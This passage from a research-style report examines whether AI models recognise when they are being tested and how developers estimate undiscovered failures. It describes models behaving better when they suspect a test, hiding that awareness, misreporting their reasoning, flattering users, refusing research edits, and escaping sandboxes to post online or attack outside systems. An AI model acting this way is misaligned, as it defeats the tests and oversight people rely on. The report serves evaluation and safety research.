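and the same formula with d_dep gives R_dep. If test and deployment match in every other way, subtracting one from the other gives

R_dep − R_test = (d_test − d_dep)(b − a)

Suppose the coding agent treats 99% of test runs and 5% of real sessions as tests. It wrongly deletes files in 0.1% of the sessions it treats as tests and 0.5% of the others. It would then wrongly delete files in about 0.10% of test runs and 0.48% of real sessions, so testing would underestimate the real rate by almost four-fifths.

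The gap is zero if either bracket is zero. A developer can therefore try to make tests and real sessions equally recognisable, or to build a model that behaves the same in both. The formula does not include what the model says about being tested, although that is the easiest of the three to observe.

### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

Souly and colleagues distinguish between recognising a test from its environment, such as an implausible tool reply, and recognising it from the task itself. To separate the two, they built a scaffold that imitates Claude Code's tools and pattern of requests. They summarised their own staff's coding sessions as tasks, ran those tasks in the scaffold, and asked models to pick out the test from a pair of transcripts. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

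The same scaffold was much less convincing when the task gave models an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. Models could usually tell these sessions from real ones, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject.

Souly and colleagues think awareness from the task may be unavoidable. Many dangerous acts are possible only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models, so a model that knows how people normally use it has good reason to be suspicious when given such work. They argue that this does no harm if the same tasks are equally common in deployment, because the model would be just as suspicious there, and d_test would equal d_dep in the formula. The argument is sound, but it doesn't cover work that nobody has yet given to a deployed model, and developers often want to test a model on such work before deploying it there.

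### How well models detect tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark of models' ability to recognise a test, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The nine models tested had AUROC scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. If two test transcripts score 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a test transcript with a real one. The test transcript scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

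*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether somebody will use the output or score it. The transcript's score is the share of the model's answers that point to a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model because a fixed set had lowered some models' AUROC by as much as 0.08.

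The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. This is consistent with the concern that more capable models are better at detecting tests, but the comparison covers only a few models per company, and Anthropic's models also differ in size.

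Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well a model recognises tests unprompted, since a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed without being asked. But a model could hide its ability by answering dishonestly, and they did not test for that.

Williams and colleagues found a much sharper contrast when they used GPT-5.2 as a detector. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. The result therefore shows how little traditional tests resemble ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about whether GPT-5.2 would notice a subtle clue.

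When the team replayed GPT-5.2 on real conversations, three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic: the detection rate, how often the model said it was being tested, and how often it reasoned about how its answers would be graded or overseen. This is good evidence for replay, but the earlier replies in these conversations came from GPT-5.2 itself, whereas before a release they come from an older model.

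Those earlier replies can affect how test-like a conversation seems to a model. Li and colleagues had six models score how test-like one another's transcripts of real coding work seemed. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. When the researchers removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judging model rewrite them, the original writer's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation.

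This shows that a replayed conversation may look more or less like a test depending on which model wrote the part that remains. It doesn't show that models can tell when a conversation is a replay. The effect is probably small when OpenAI replays one GPT-5 model's conversations with the next, since the clearest difference was between Claude and the other companies' models. It matters more when outsiders test one company's model on another's conversations. It could also have affected the 62% result, because all the real sessions in that comparison came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whichever model was judging.

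### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from steering, which means adding numbers to a model's activations. Angell and colleagues used steering to make models refuse less. To choose the numbers, researchers can compare the model's activations on pairs of prompts, telling it in one that it is talking to a real user and in the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference is a direction they can strengthen or weaken.

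According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model's remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic found that steering this model, and later Claude Opus 4.7, along directions related to awareness of being tested changed behaviour relevant to safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering changed how often other models complied with harmful requests.

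In *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. This is according to Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), who also cite an experiment in which similar edits did change how often models acted covertly.

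These findings may be compatible, because a model's remarks about being tested can be nearly unrelated to what probes detect in its activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open models. At each model's best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's remarks never exceeded 0.19. Deleting "this looks like a test" from a model's reasoning could therefore leave the internal signal in place.

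Steering, by contrast, may change too much. Steering along a direction that separates "evaluator" from "real user" may also affect how cautious or formal the model is, which could alter its behaviour even if its awareness of being tested stays the same.

Comparing runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't is less reliable than either method. For example, a blunt request for help with a crime may lead the model both to refuse and to say that this must be a test, even if the remark has no effect on the refusal.

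Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies "metagaming", its term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside a scenario's story. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would stop it from being deployed. Between the end of capabilities training and the model's release, metagaming in this scenario rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

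Together, the experiments make it likely that recognising a test changes how some models behave in some tests. But a developer can't use them to work out b − a for a new model, and even its sign can vary. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked that it was being tested so often that the results weren't reliable.

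### Why silence is weak evidence

If a model says more often that it is being tested, that is fairly good evidence that it is detecting more tests. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI did not train it on alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase in metagaming, because in at least one scenario metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

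A fall in metagaming is harder to interpret. In a scenario that tempted o3 to falsify a log, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of that training and release, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

In at least one case, a newer model recognised tests more often than its predecessor but remarked on them less, so counting remarks alone would have suggested that awareness had fallen. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and asked each model afterwards whether it had been in a test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the share of tests identified rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the share in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0%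 to 2.3%.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that recognises tests without saying so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose models print the sign § whenever they recognise an evaluation. They then trained it on examples of reasoning with every mention of testing or the sign removed. The sign shows when the model has treated a prompt as a test, whether or not its reasoning mentions one.

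On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model printed § in 99.9% of its answers, but its reasoning mentioned a test question in only 20% of the runs that a judge checked. When the system prompt stated that the session was not an evaluation, the model printed § in 0.5% of answers, so it was responding to more than the format of the questions.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using methods that had no information about what § meant. Besides probes, they used the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, and Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The best version of each method had a median AUROC across four benchmarks of 0.66 for probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for Activation Oracles. These figures are modest, and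 they overstate how well the methods would do in practice because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the results.

The experiment shows that silent awareness is possible and that current tools would often miss it. It doesn't show how common such awareness is in commercial models, because the researchers trained their model to stay silent. The model also reacted mainly to exam-like questions. It printed the sign in only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a test made up of harmful requests.

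Models can also say in their written reasoning that something didn't influence them when their answers show that it did. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until the number fell on that side, while stating that they were giving an honest figure. The experiment didn't study whether models recognise tests, but it is a reason to doubt a model's statement that it is treating a scenario as real.

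Discarding runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. Petri, the auditing tool that Souly and colleagues adapted, can undo part of a conversation when the model suspects a test and try a different approach. The final version may then contain no suspicion, or only suspicion that the auditor missed. Souly and colleagues expect missed suspicion to have a minor effect for current models, but the effect would grow if models learned to say less.

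### Making tests harder to recognise

Replay removes many clues at once, because real users wrote the messages. But it requires suitable records, and those records may contain no opportunity for the dangerous act a developer wants to test. Auditors therefore still have to invent scenarios, and they have several methods to try to make them look real.

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a method called critique refinement. At each turn of a Petri audit, the auditor model writes four candidate messages or tool replies for the target, the model under test. A copy of the target criticises each candidate, the auditor revises it, and the target keeps either the original or the revision, whichever looks more like real use. After two such rounds, a knockout tournament among the four resulting candidates determines which one the audit uses.

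They also tried placing the target in a real agent scaffold, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool definitions matched those of the product. This table shows realism win rates, where 50% is chance. The scaffold results cover only coding scenarios:

| Target model | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | With a real scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
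| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Using both methods in coding scenarios worked better than either alone, but Opus 4.8 still ranked the real transcript as more realistic in 93% of comparisons after critique refinement. The methods reduce the number of clues, but a capable model that looks for them can usually find some.

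Critique refinement costs about as much as running an ordinary audit for 235 turns instead of 30. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried the longer audit, spreading the extra turns over several branches of the conversation. The worst branch showed more worrying behaviour than the refined audits but was less realistic. They recommend longer audits for provoking as much misbehaviour as possible from current models, which rarely seem to game tests, and refinement for anyone who suspects a model of gaming them.

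More seriously, refinement moves audits away from the behaviour they were meant to test. Each audit begins with an instruction describing that behaviour, and transcripts followed the instruction less closely as refinement increased. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the coding agent will hide a mistake from an angry manager. Removing the manager's threats and the mistake's improbable consequences would make the session more believable, but might leave the agent with no reason to hide the mistake. The auditor could then learn little about concealment from a low failure rate.

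The drift was steepest for GPT-5.5, which took the audit's purpose into account in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In a small trial with ten scenarios, the audits went back to testing what they were meant to test when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticisms and GPT-5.5 remained the target. The drift therefore comes partly from the feedback, which an auditor can change. Realism also improved in the audits that stayed on topic, so the gains don't come only from avoiding difficult scenarios.

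The realistic audits found some failures that would justify the effort of running them. In ordinary audits, the harmful part of a request was often obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the auditor placed a similar harm inside routine work, the model sometimes went along with it, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. An audit that tested only the obvious version would have missed this.

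Models may also refuse to help make tests more realistic. Opus 4.8 declined to give feedback on high-stakes actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. Souly and colleagues describe a researcher who asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher justified the request in writing, and a preview version of Opus 4.5 refused even then.

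Steering can weaken a model's recognition of a test without changing the test. In Donnelly and colleagues' silent model, steering towards "deployment" cut the rate of the § sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 0.2%. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it cut the rate only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Telling the model that the session was not an evaluation cut the rate to 0.1%, but telling it that it was in deployment left the rate at 98.3%. The denial may have worked unusually well because this model's training tied the sign so closely to the word "evaluation".

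Steering also requires access to the model's internals, and steering too strongly can damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that one model returned empty answers at some steering strengths. Even when steering works, the tester is measuring an altered version of the model and has to assume that steering changed only its awareness of being tested.

A developer could instead train the model to stop reasoning about tests, but OpenAI warns that this may only teach the model to avoid detection. The developer would then lose the remarks that revealed the problem, and the model might keep the behaviour.

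### Acts that a tester cannot stage

A stronger objection is that no remedy can fully work for the most dangerous acts. A developer testing whether an agent would sabotage a power station can't use a real one. The test must therefore differ from the real situation in some way, and a sufficiently capable model might discover the difference.

A difference between a test and deployment helps a model recognise the test only if the model can observe some sign of it before acting. For an act that takes a single command, a tester can copy a real session up to that point, intercept the command and end the run. Any damage would have come after the command, so its absence can't reveal the test. Acts that take many steps are harder to stage, because each simulated reply may contain a clue.

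A model can also suspect a test because real opportunities are rare, even if the copy has no flaws. Suppose developers stage 10,000 perfect copies of an opportunity for sabotage for every real one. A model that knew this could calculate that any given opportunity has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being real. It would reach the same answer on the real occasion, because it couldn't tell that occasion from the copies. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would therefore behave well on the real occasion too, and the tests would have predicted its behaviour correctly.

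This protection lasts only while the copies remain convincing. It also depends on the model's uncertainty about being watched, which is less reliable than an unwillingness to cause harm. OpenAI warns that a model whose good behaviour depends on its beliefs about monitoring may misbehave in deployment when it concludes that nobody is monitoring it.

A model might also wait for evidence that no tester can safely provide. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when highly confident it won't be caught. For example, an agent might act only after copying itself to an outside computer and confirming that the copy worked. This condition works like a hidden trigger, and to reproduce it faithfully, the tester would have to let a real copy escape.

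Developers can test an agent by letting it actually carry out smaller acts of the same kind, such as deleting a file that has a backup. This gives some evidence of how the agent would behave in larger acts, such as those affecting a power station, but doesn't establish it, because the agent may act differently when more is at stake.

A safe test therefore need not always be detectably different from deployment. For short acts in familiar settings, real records supply everything the model sees before it acts. It is much more plausible that a safe test must be detectably different when the act needs long interaction with the world, or becomes possible only after something dangerous has already happened.

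### Mistaking real use for a test

Real use can also be mistaken for a test. The detector flagged 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations, mostly ones in which users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. When six models judged transcripts of real coding work, about half of their answers indicated a test. That experiment used only two questions, so the exact figure means little, but it shows that models can readily classify real work as artificial when asked.

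Such reasoning is much rarer when unprompted. OpenAI manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and about 0.01% of conversations sampled from its staff's coding sessions.

Mistaking even a few real sessions for tests could matter if a model takes more risks in sessions it treats as tests, perhaps because nothing there seems to have consequences. Suppose the coding agent wrongly deletes files in 5% of the sessions it treats as tests and 0.1% of the others, and again treats 99% of test runs and 5% of real sessions as tests. It then wrongly deletes files in about 4.95% of test runs and 0.35% of real sessions, so the test overstates the danger 14-fold. But nearly three-quarters of the real failures occur in sessions the agent has mistaken for tests. A developer who dismissed the test failures because the test was obviously artificial would overlook the main cause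 of the real ones.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that another reason models might behave worse in tests is that they supply the misbehaviour researchers seem to want. Even when a system prompt told models they were in deployment, they classified the session as an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time. Passages written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points.

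The sessions were experiments, so "evaluation" was the correct answer. The result therefore supports the claim that a system prompt can't convince a model it is in deployment more strongly than the claim that models misjudge real users. But writing style affected the models' judgements, and many real users of coding agents write much like the researchers who test them, so models might mistake those users for testers.

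A model that recognises a test can also wrongly assume that nothing real is at stake. Some of the laboratories' test environments turned out to reach real systems, and an agent that took more risks there because it had recognised a test could have done real damage.

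## From simulation results to a claim that all hazards are found

After thousands of simulated runs, the company testing the coding agent has a list of the failures it found. To claim that the list is complete, the company needs test conditions that include whatever causes failures in deployment, enough runs for rare failures to occur, and an audit that recognises failures nobody anticipated.

For any one kind of failure, the number of times the audit can expect to notice it is

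n · r · s

where n is the number of runs, r is the share of test runs that contain the failure, and s is the chance that the audit recognises it when it occurs. If the runs are independent, the chance that the audit never notices the failure is about e^(−nrs). With 100,000 runs, a failure in one run per 10,000 and an audit that recognises half of all cases, that chance is under 1%. If the audit recognises only one case in 100, it is about 90%. And if r or s is zero, no number of runs will help.

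Williams and colleagues argue that when developers replay a representative sample of conversations, coverage depends largely on simulating enough of them (n) and auditing them with enough sensitivity (s). Developers can pay for a larger n, but they know much less about how sensitive their audits are.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an update to its model GPT-4o. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt in response. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

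OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

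Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of real users received the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response.

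The weak point was s, because the A/B test measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. Ratings had also helped to train the model, which made them an especially poor way to discover that training had gone wrong. The fidelity gap can't explain why the test missed the behaviour, since an A/B test uses real people and the real product, and its conditions are about as close to deployment as a test can get. The behaviour wasn't too rare to sample either, since OpenAI recognised it within days of launch.

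OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. So sycophancy could have been on a complete list of hazards and still have reached users, because nobody was measuring it.

An open-ended audit, in which a language model checks replies for any kind of problem, might have worked better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it might have missed the same problem if similar ratings had trained the auditing model to treat agreeable answers as good. The best warning came from people who sensed a problem but couldn't say what it was. OpenAI now says it will block launches on such evidence even when the A/B test looks good.

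### OpenAI's detection threshold

A year later, Williams and colleagues put a number on how common a new failure must be before an audit should find it. They registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT above a certain rate, and calculated the rate from four quantities:

- The audit will find any new type that occurs at least 10 times in the sample.
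- There are at most 10 new types.
- The total chance of missing a type at or above the threshold should be no more than 5%.
- The sample contains about 700,000 replies.

The chance of missing at least one of 10 types is at most the sum of the chances of missing each one. Limiting each type's chance to 0.05/10, or 0.5%, therefore keeps the overall chance within 5%. The threshold is the lowest rate θ at which a type has at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times.

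When events are rare and the sample is large, the number of occurrences closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 700,000 × θ. The condition becomes

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

and the solution is λ ≈ 20. In other words, a type has to be common enough to turn up 20 times on average before the chance of seeing fewer than 10 cases falls to 0.5%. The threshold is then

θ ≈ 20/700,000 ≈ 2.86 per 100,000 replies

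By the rule of three, a failure with a rate of only 0.43 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. OpenAI's threshold is nearly seven times as high because it requires ten appearances and allows for ten types.

At the scale of a popular product, a type of failure just below the threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 would still occur about 34,000 times in 1.2 billion replies. The calculation does not account for severity, though 34,000 needless requests for confirmation would be a nuisance and 34,000 replies that help somebody build a weapon would be a disaster.

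The audit found no new type, as predicted. But the 700,000 replies came from real conversations with GPT-5.4, between one and three weeks after its release, so the threshold applies to what OpenAI could learn from deployment. A simulation before release would detect less. With 200,000 simulated replies, the same calculation gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000, assuming the simulation produces new failures as often as real use does. OpenAI's simulation produced calculator hacking about a twentieth as often as real use did. A new failure underrepresented by the same factor would have to occur roughly 200 times per 100,000 real replies to reach the simulated threshold.

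Some of the assumptions hardly affect the threshold. For example, it would rise only to about 3.4 per 100,000 if there were up to 100 new types instead of 10. The assumption that the audit finds every type that occurs 10 times matters far more. If the audit recognised each case with a probability of one half, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. With a probability of one in 20, it would be 57 per 100,000, and for a type that the audit never recognises there is no threshold at all. Williams and colleagues state this assumption openly, but their only evidence for it is that the audit found calculator hacking.

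The result also covers only the sampled traffic, and it limits the frequency of each type separately. Ten types just under the threshold would together appear in about 29 of every 100,000 replies.

### The chance that the next run shows something new

A different method estimates the combined rate of all the kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't recorded. If f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n independent runs, then

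chance that the next run shows an unseen kind ≈ f₁/n

We can estimate the chance of seeing a new kind of failure from the failures already seen. Exactly f₁ of the n runs had a kind of failure that appeared in no other run, so each of those runs would have shown a new kind if it had come last. Since independent runs could have come in any order, f₁/n is a fair estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind.

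The same result follows from the probabilities. If kind i occurs in a run with probability pᵢ, the chance that it appears exactly once in n runs is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

which is the chance, when each run shows at most one kind of failure, that the last of the n runs shows a kind absent from all the others.

Here is how the calculation might go for 10,000 runs of the coding agent:

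| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Deleted the wrong file | 31 |
| Reported untested code as tested | 14 |
| Edited a file outside the project | 5 |
| Two other kinds, seen twice each | 4 |
| Six other kinds, seen once each | 6 |
| No failure | 9,940 |

The estimated chance that the next run produces a new kind of failure is 0.06% (6/10,000), or about one in 1,700. Six of the 60 failures so far were of a kind seen only once, so roughly one in ten of the next failures should be of a new kind. This is poor support for a claim that all hazards have been found, and a company that looked only at the overall failure rate of 0.6% would not have seen the problem.

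A count of six is noisy. If the average count were 12, six or fewer would turn up about 5% of the time, so the true chance of a surprise could be double the estimate. A count of zero would give an estimate of zero, but the true chance could still be around 3/n.

Software testers use the method in fuzzing, where they feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. In work published in 2018, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme treated each input as a captured animal and each piece of program behaviour, such as a branch of code the input runs, as a species. If a million inputs cause no crash but 50 branches have run only once, the chance that the next input does something new is about 50 in a million. As long as any crash would involve new behaviour, the chance of a crash is no higher than that, and testers can use this estimate to decide when to stop.

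Many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that gave interesting results. This changes the chance of a discovery during the campaign, which biases the simple estimate. An auditing tool that keeps returning to prompts that caused trouble would bias it in the same way. Replaying a uniform random sample of conversations fits the estimate's assumptions much better.

Even then, the estimate applies only to the conditions of the sample. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which claims to have saved lost work only after a time-out, does this in one of every 20 sessions with a time-out. Since a tenth of real sessions have one, this failure occurs in 0.5% of deployment sessions. In a test whose tools always answer, it never occurs, so it can't be among the kinds seen once. The estimate of 0.06% may be correct for the test even though surprises are at least eight times as common in deployment.

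The estimate also depends on how failures are grouped into kinds. A company that grouped the six single cases with the deletions as "misuse of tools" would get an estimate of zero without having made the agent any safer. Williams and colleagues guarded against this in their audit by registering rules in advance for deciding whether a behaviour was new. Failures that aren't recognised as failures aren't counted either, so a sycophantic model could have had a Good-Turing estimate of zero.

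### Arguing for safety without a complete list

None of these numbers comes close to showing that a list of hazards is complete. But developers may not need to show that if they can argue that unlisted hazards will be discovered early or do little damage.

One way to find hazards that tests miss is to release the system in stages and watch it closely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for its models: sandboxed research, practical work by its own staff, and release to outsiders. Each stage needs a safety review before the next begins. The great advantage of this approach is that the system runs under real conditions, including ones nobody thought of. During limited use by staff, OpenAI discovered failures of its long-running model that its tests had missed.

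A staged release can also reveal a rare failure before it happens many times. If an agent fails once in 10,000 sessions, a first stage of 30,000 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and produces three on average. Releasing the agent immediately to a million sessions a day would produce about 100 failures a day until somebody noticed.

A staged release only works if the world can withstand the first few failures and somebody recognises them. GPT-4o's A/B test was a small staged release, and OpenAI decided to go ahead based on its results. Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, a company's engineers are unlikely to ask its coding agent for personal advice, though later users might.

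Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. When the long-running model broke out of its restricted environment to post an improved training method on a public site, OpenAI quickly closed the post. By then several people had seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries in the contest cited it. Nobody was hurt, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to retract.

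Analysts can instead start with the harms and work down to their causes, as in the hazard analysis that Leveson and Thomas teach. For example, if a customer sees a password, the agent must have written something that contained the password and reached the customer, so it must have read a file with the password in it. The top level of the resulting tree of causes can be complete. The coding agent can affect the world only through its tool calls or through text that somebody or something reads, so every harm it causes must involve at least one of these.

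That completeness comes from using vague categories, and it gets harder to keep at each level down. "Text that somebody reads", for example, covers flattery, invented facts, bad medical advice and anything else words can do. Analysts may be able to follow the branches far enough to design safeguards for an agent with four tools and one job, but nobody knows where to stop for a general-purpose chatbot. The method also doesn't estimate how often each hazard occurs.

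A company can rule out some failures it has never imagined by restricting what the agent can do. An agent whose account has no permission to delete files can't delete one, regardless of the prompt, the length of the session or whether it thinks it is in a test. Srivastava includes such architectural constraints among the safeguards needed for worst-case assurance when testing from outside can't provide it. Restricting the agent is the only one of these approaches that can protect against a hidden trigger nobody has found.

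Restricting an agent makes it less useful, since engineers want one that can tidy up their folders. The argument also fails if the agent can get around the restriction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most capable models with no live internet access. It puts them behind several layers of isolation and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. It also concluded from the incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

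Those escape attempts are simulations too, so they can't prove that no way out exists. But the problem is smaller, because engineers wrote the firewall's rules and can read them, while no one can read a model's weights in the same way. Restrictions still don't prevent harm from the actions they permit. GPT-4o, for example, encouraged users' bad ideas without using any forbidden tool.

Evidence from a model's internals could in principle help where its behaviour tells a tester nothing. If a probe can tell when a trigger has switched the model into its unsafe state, the tester needn't wait for a visible failure. Srivastava calculates a number of samples that is enough to estimate the deployment failure rate to within an error of ε with a probe, with a chance η of missing that accuracy:

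m ≥ (18/(γ²ε²)) ln(12/η)

Here γ is the probe's accuracy on triggered inputs plus its accuracy on the others, minus one. A useless probe has a γ of 0 and a perfect one has a γ of 1. With 90% accuracy on both, γ is 0.8, and about 1.5 million samples are enough to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence. To get within 0.01 percentage points, which is closer to the precision needed for rare failures, the formula gives 15 billion samples. These sample sizes are enough even in the worst case, so a tester might need fewer.

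The larger problem is that Srivastava allows this kind of tester to use samples from deployment, which a developer doesn't have before release. The calculation also assumes that the probe responds to the right unsafe state, so somebody has to know at least roughly what that state is. A probe for deception may not help find a failure that doesn't involve deception.

Outsiders will soon be able to combine several kinds of evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals during training. Another, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could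 detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The argument depends heavily on the last claim. Without it, subversion could have occurred without anybody recognising it, which is the problem of s again. Even if all four claims hold, they concern one hazard that is already on everybody's list. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

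### What safety cases ask about unknown hazards

Authors who write about AI safety cases mostly don't demand proof that a hazard list is complete. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and Feakins and colleagues describe the aim as showing that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Both definitions allow for hazards that nobody has found, if there is reason to think the remaining risk is tolerable. Giving that reason is hard because a developer can't add up the risks of hazards it hasn't identified.

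Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) starts with unacceptable outcomes and works down to the ways parts of an AI system might cause them. It sorts the arguments a developer can make into four groups: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability depends least on foresight. If a model can't write working malware at all, it doesn't matter which prompt might lead it to try. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, which is when developers need it most. The paper also proposes that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that someone is responsible for finding the ways a catastrophe could happen that the developer left out.

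OpenAI has adopted a similar idea for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". Emergent complexity is a looser idea than Bedau's weak emergence, but it raises much the same worry, that engineers can't tell what the next system will do from knowing the last one.

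The guidelines give more detail on finding gaps than on proving that there are none. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, once a team has written its safety case, another staff member looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. There must also be a plan for pausing all affected training if a new problem undermines the argument.

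The monitoring the guidelines require, by contrast, is meant to catch known types of misalignment. Finding unknown types depends mostly on what the dissenter thinks of and on luck during the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They therefore give no guidance on what a company should claim about unknown hazards when it releases a model.

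UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but doesn't set a number of test miles that would make a car safe. It includes long lists of things the safety case should consider, so developers are less likely to forget a hazard that others have already encountered. Developers must also treat the hazard list as unfinished by planning for surprises and continuing to collect data from the road after release, including data that could disprove their safety case.

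The standard does this through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the data cross the limit, the claim is false and the developer has to fix either the system or the argument, even if no accident has happened. For example, suppose the claim is that the coding agent deletes the wrong file in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions. The developer would then count such deletions in real use.

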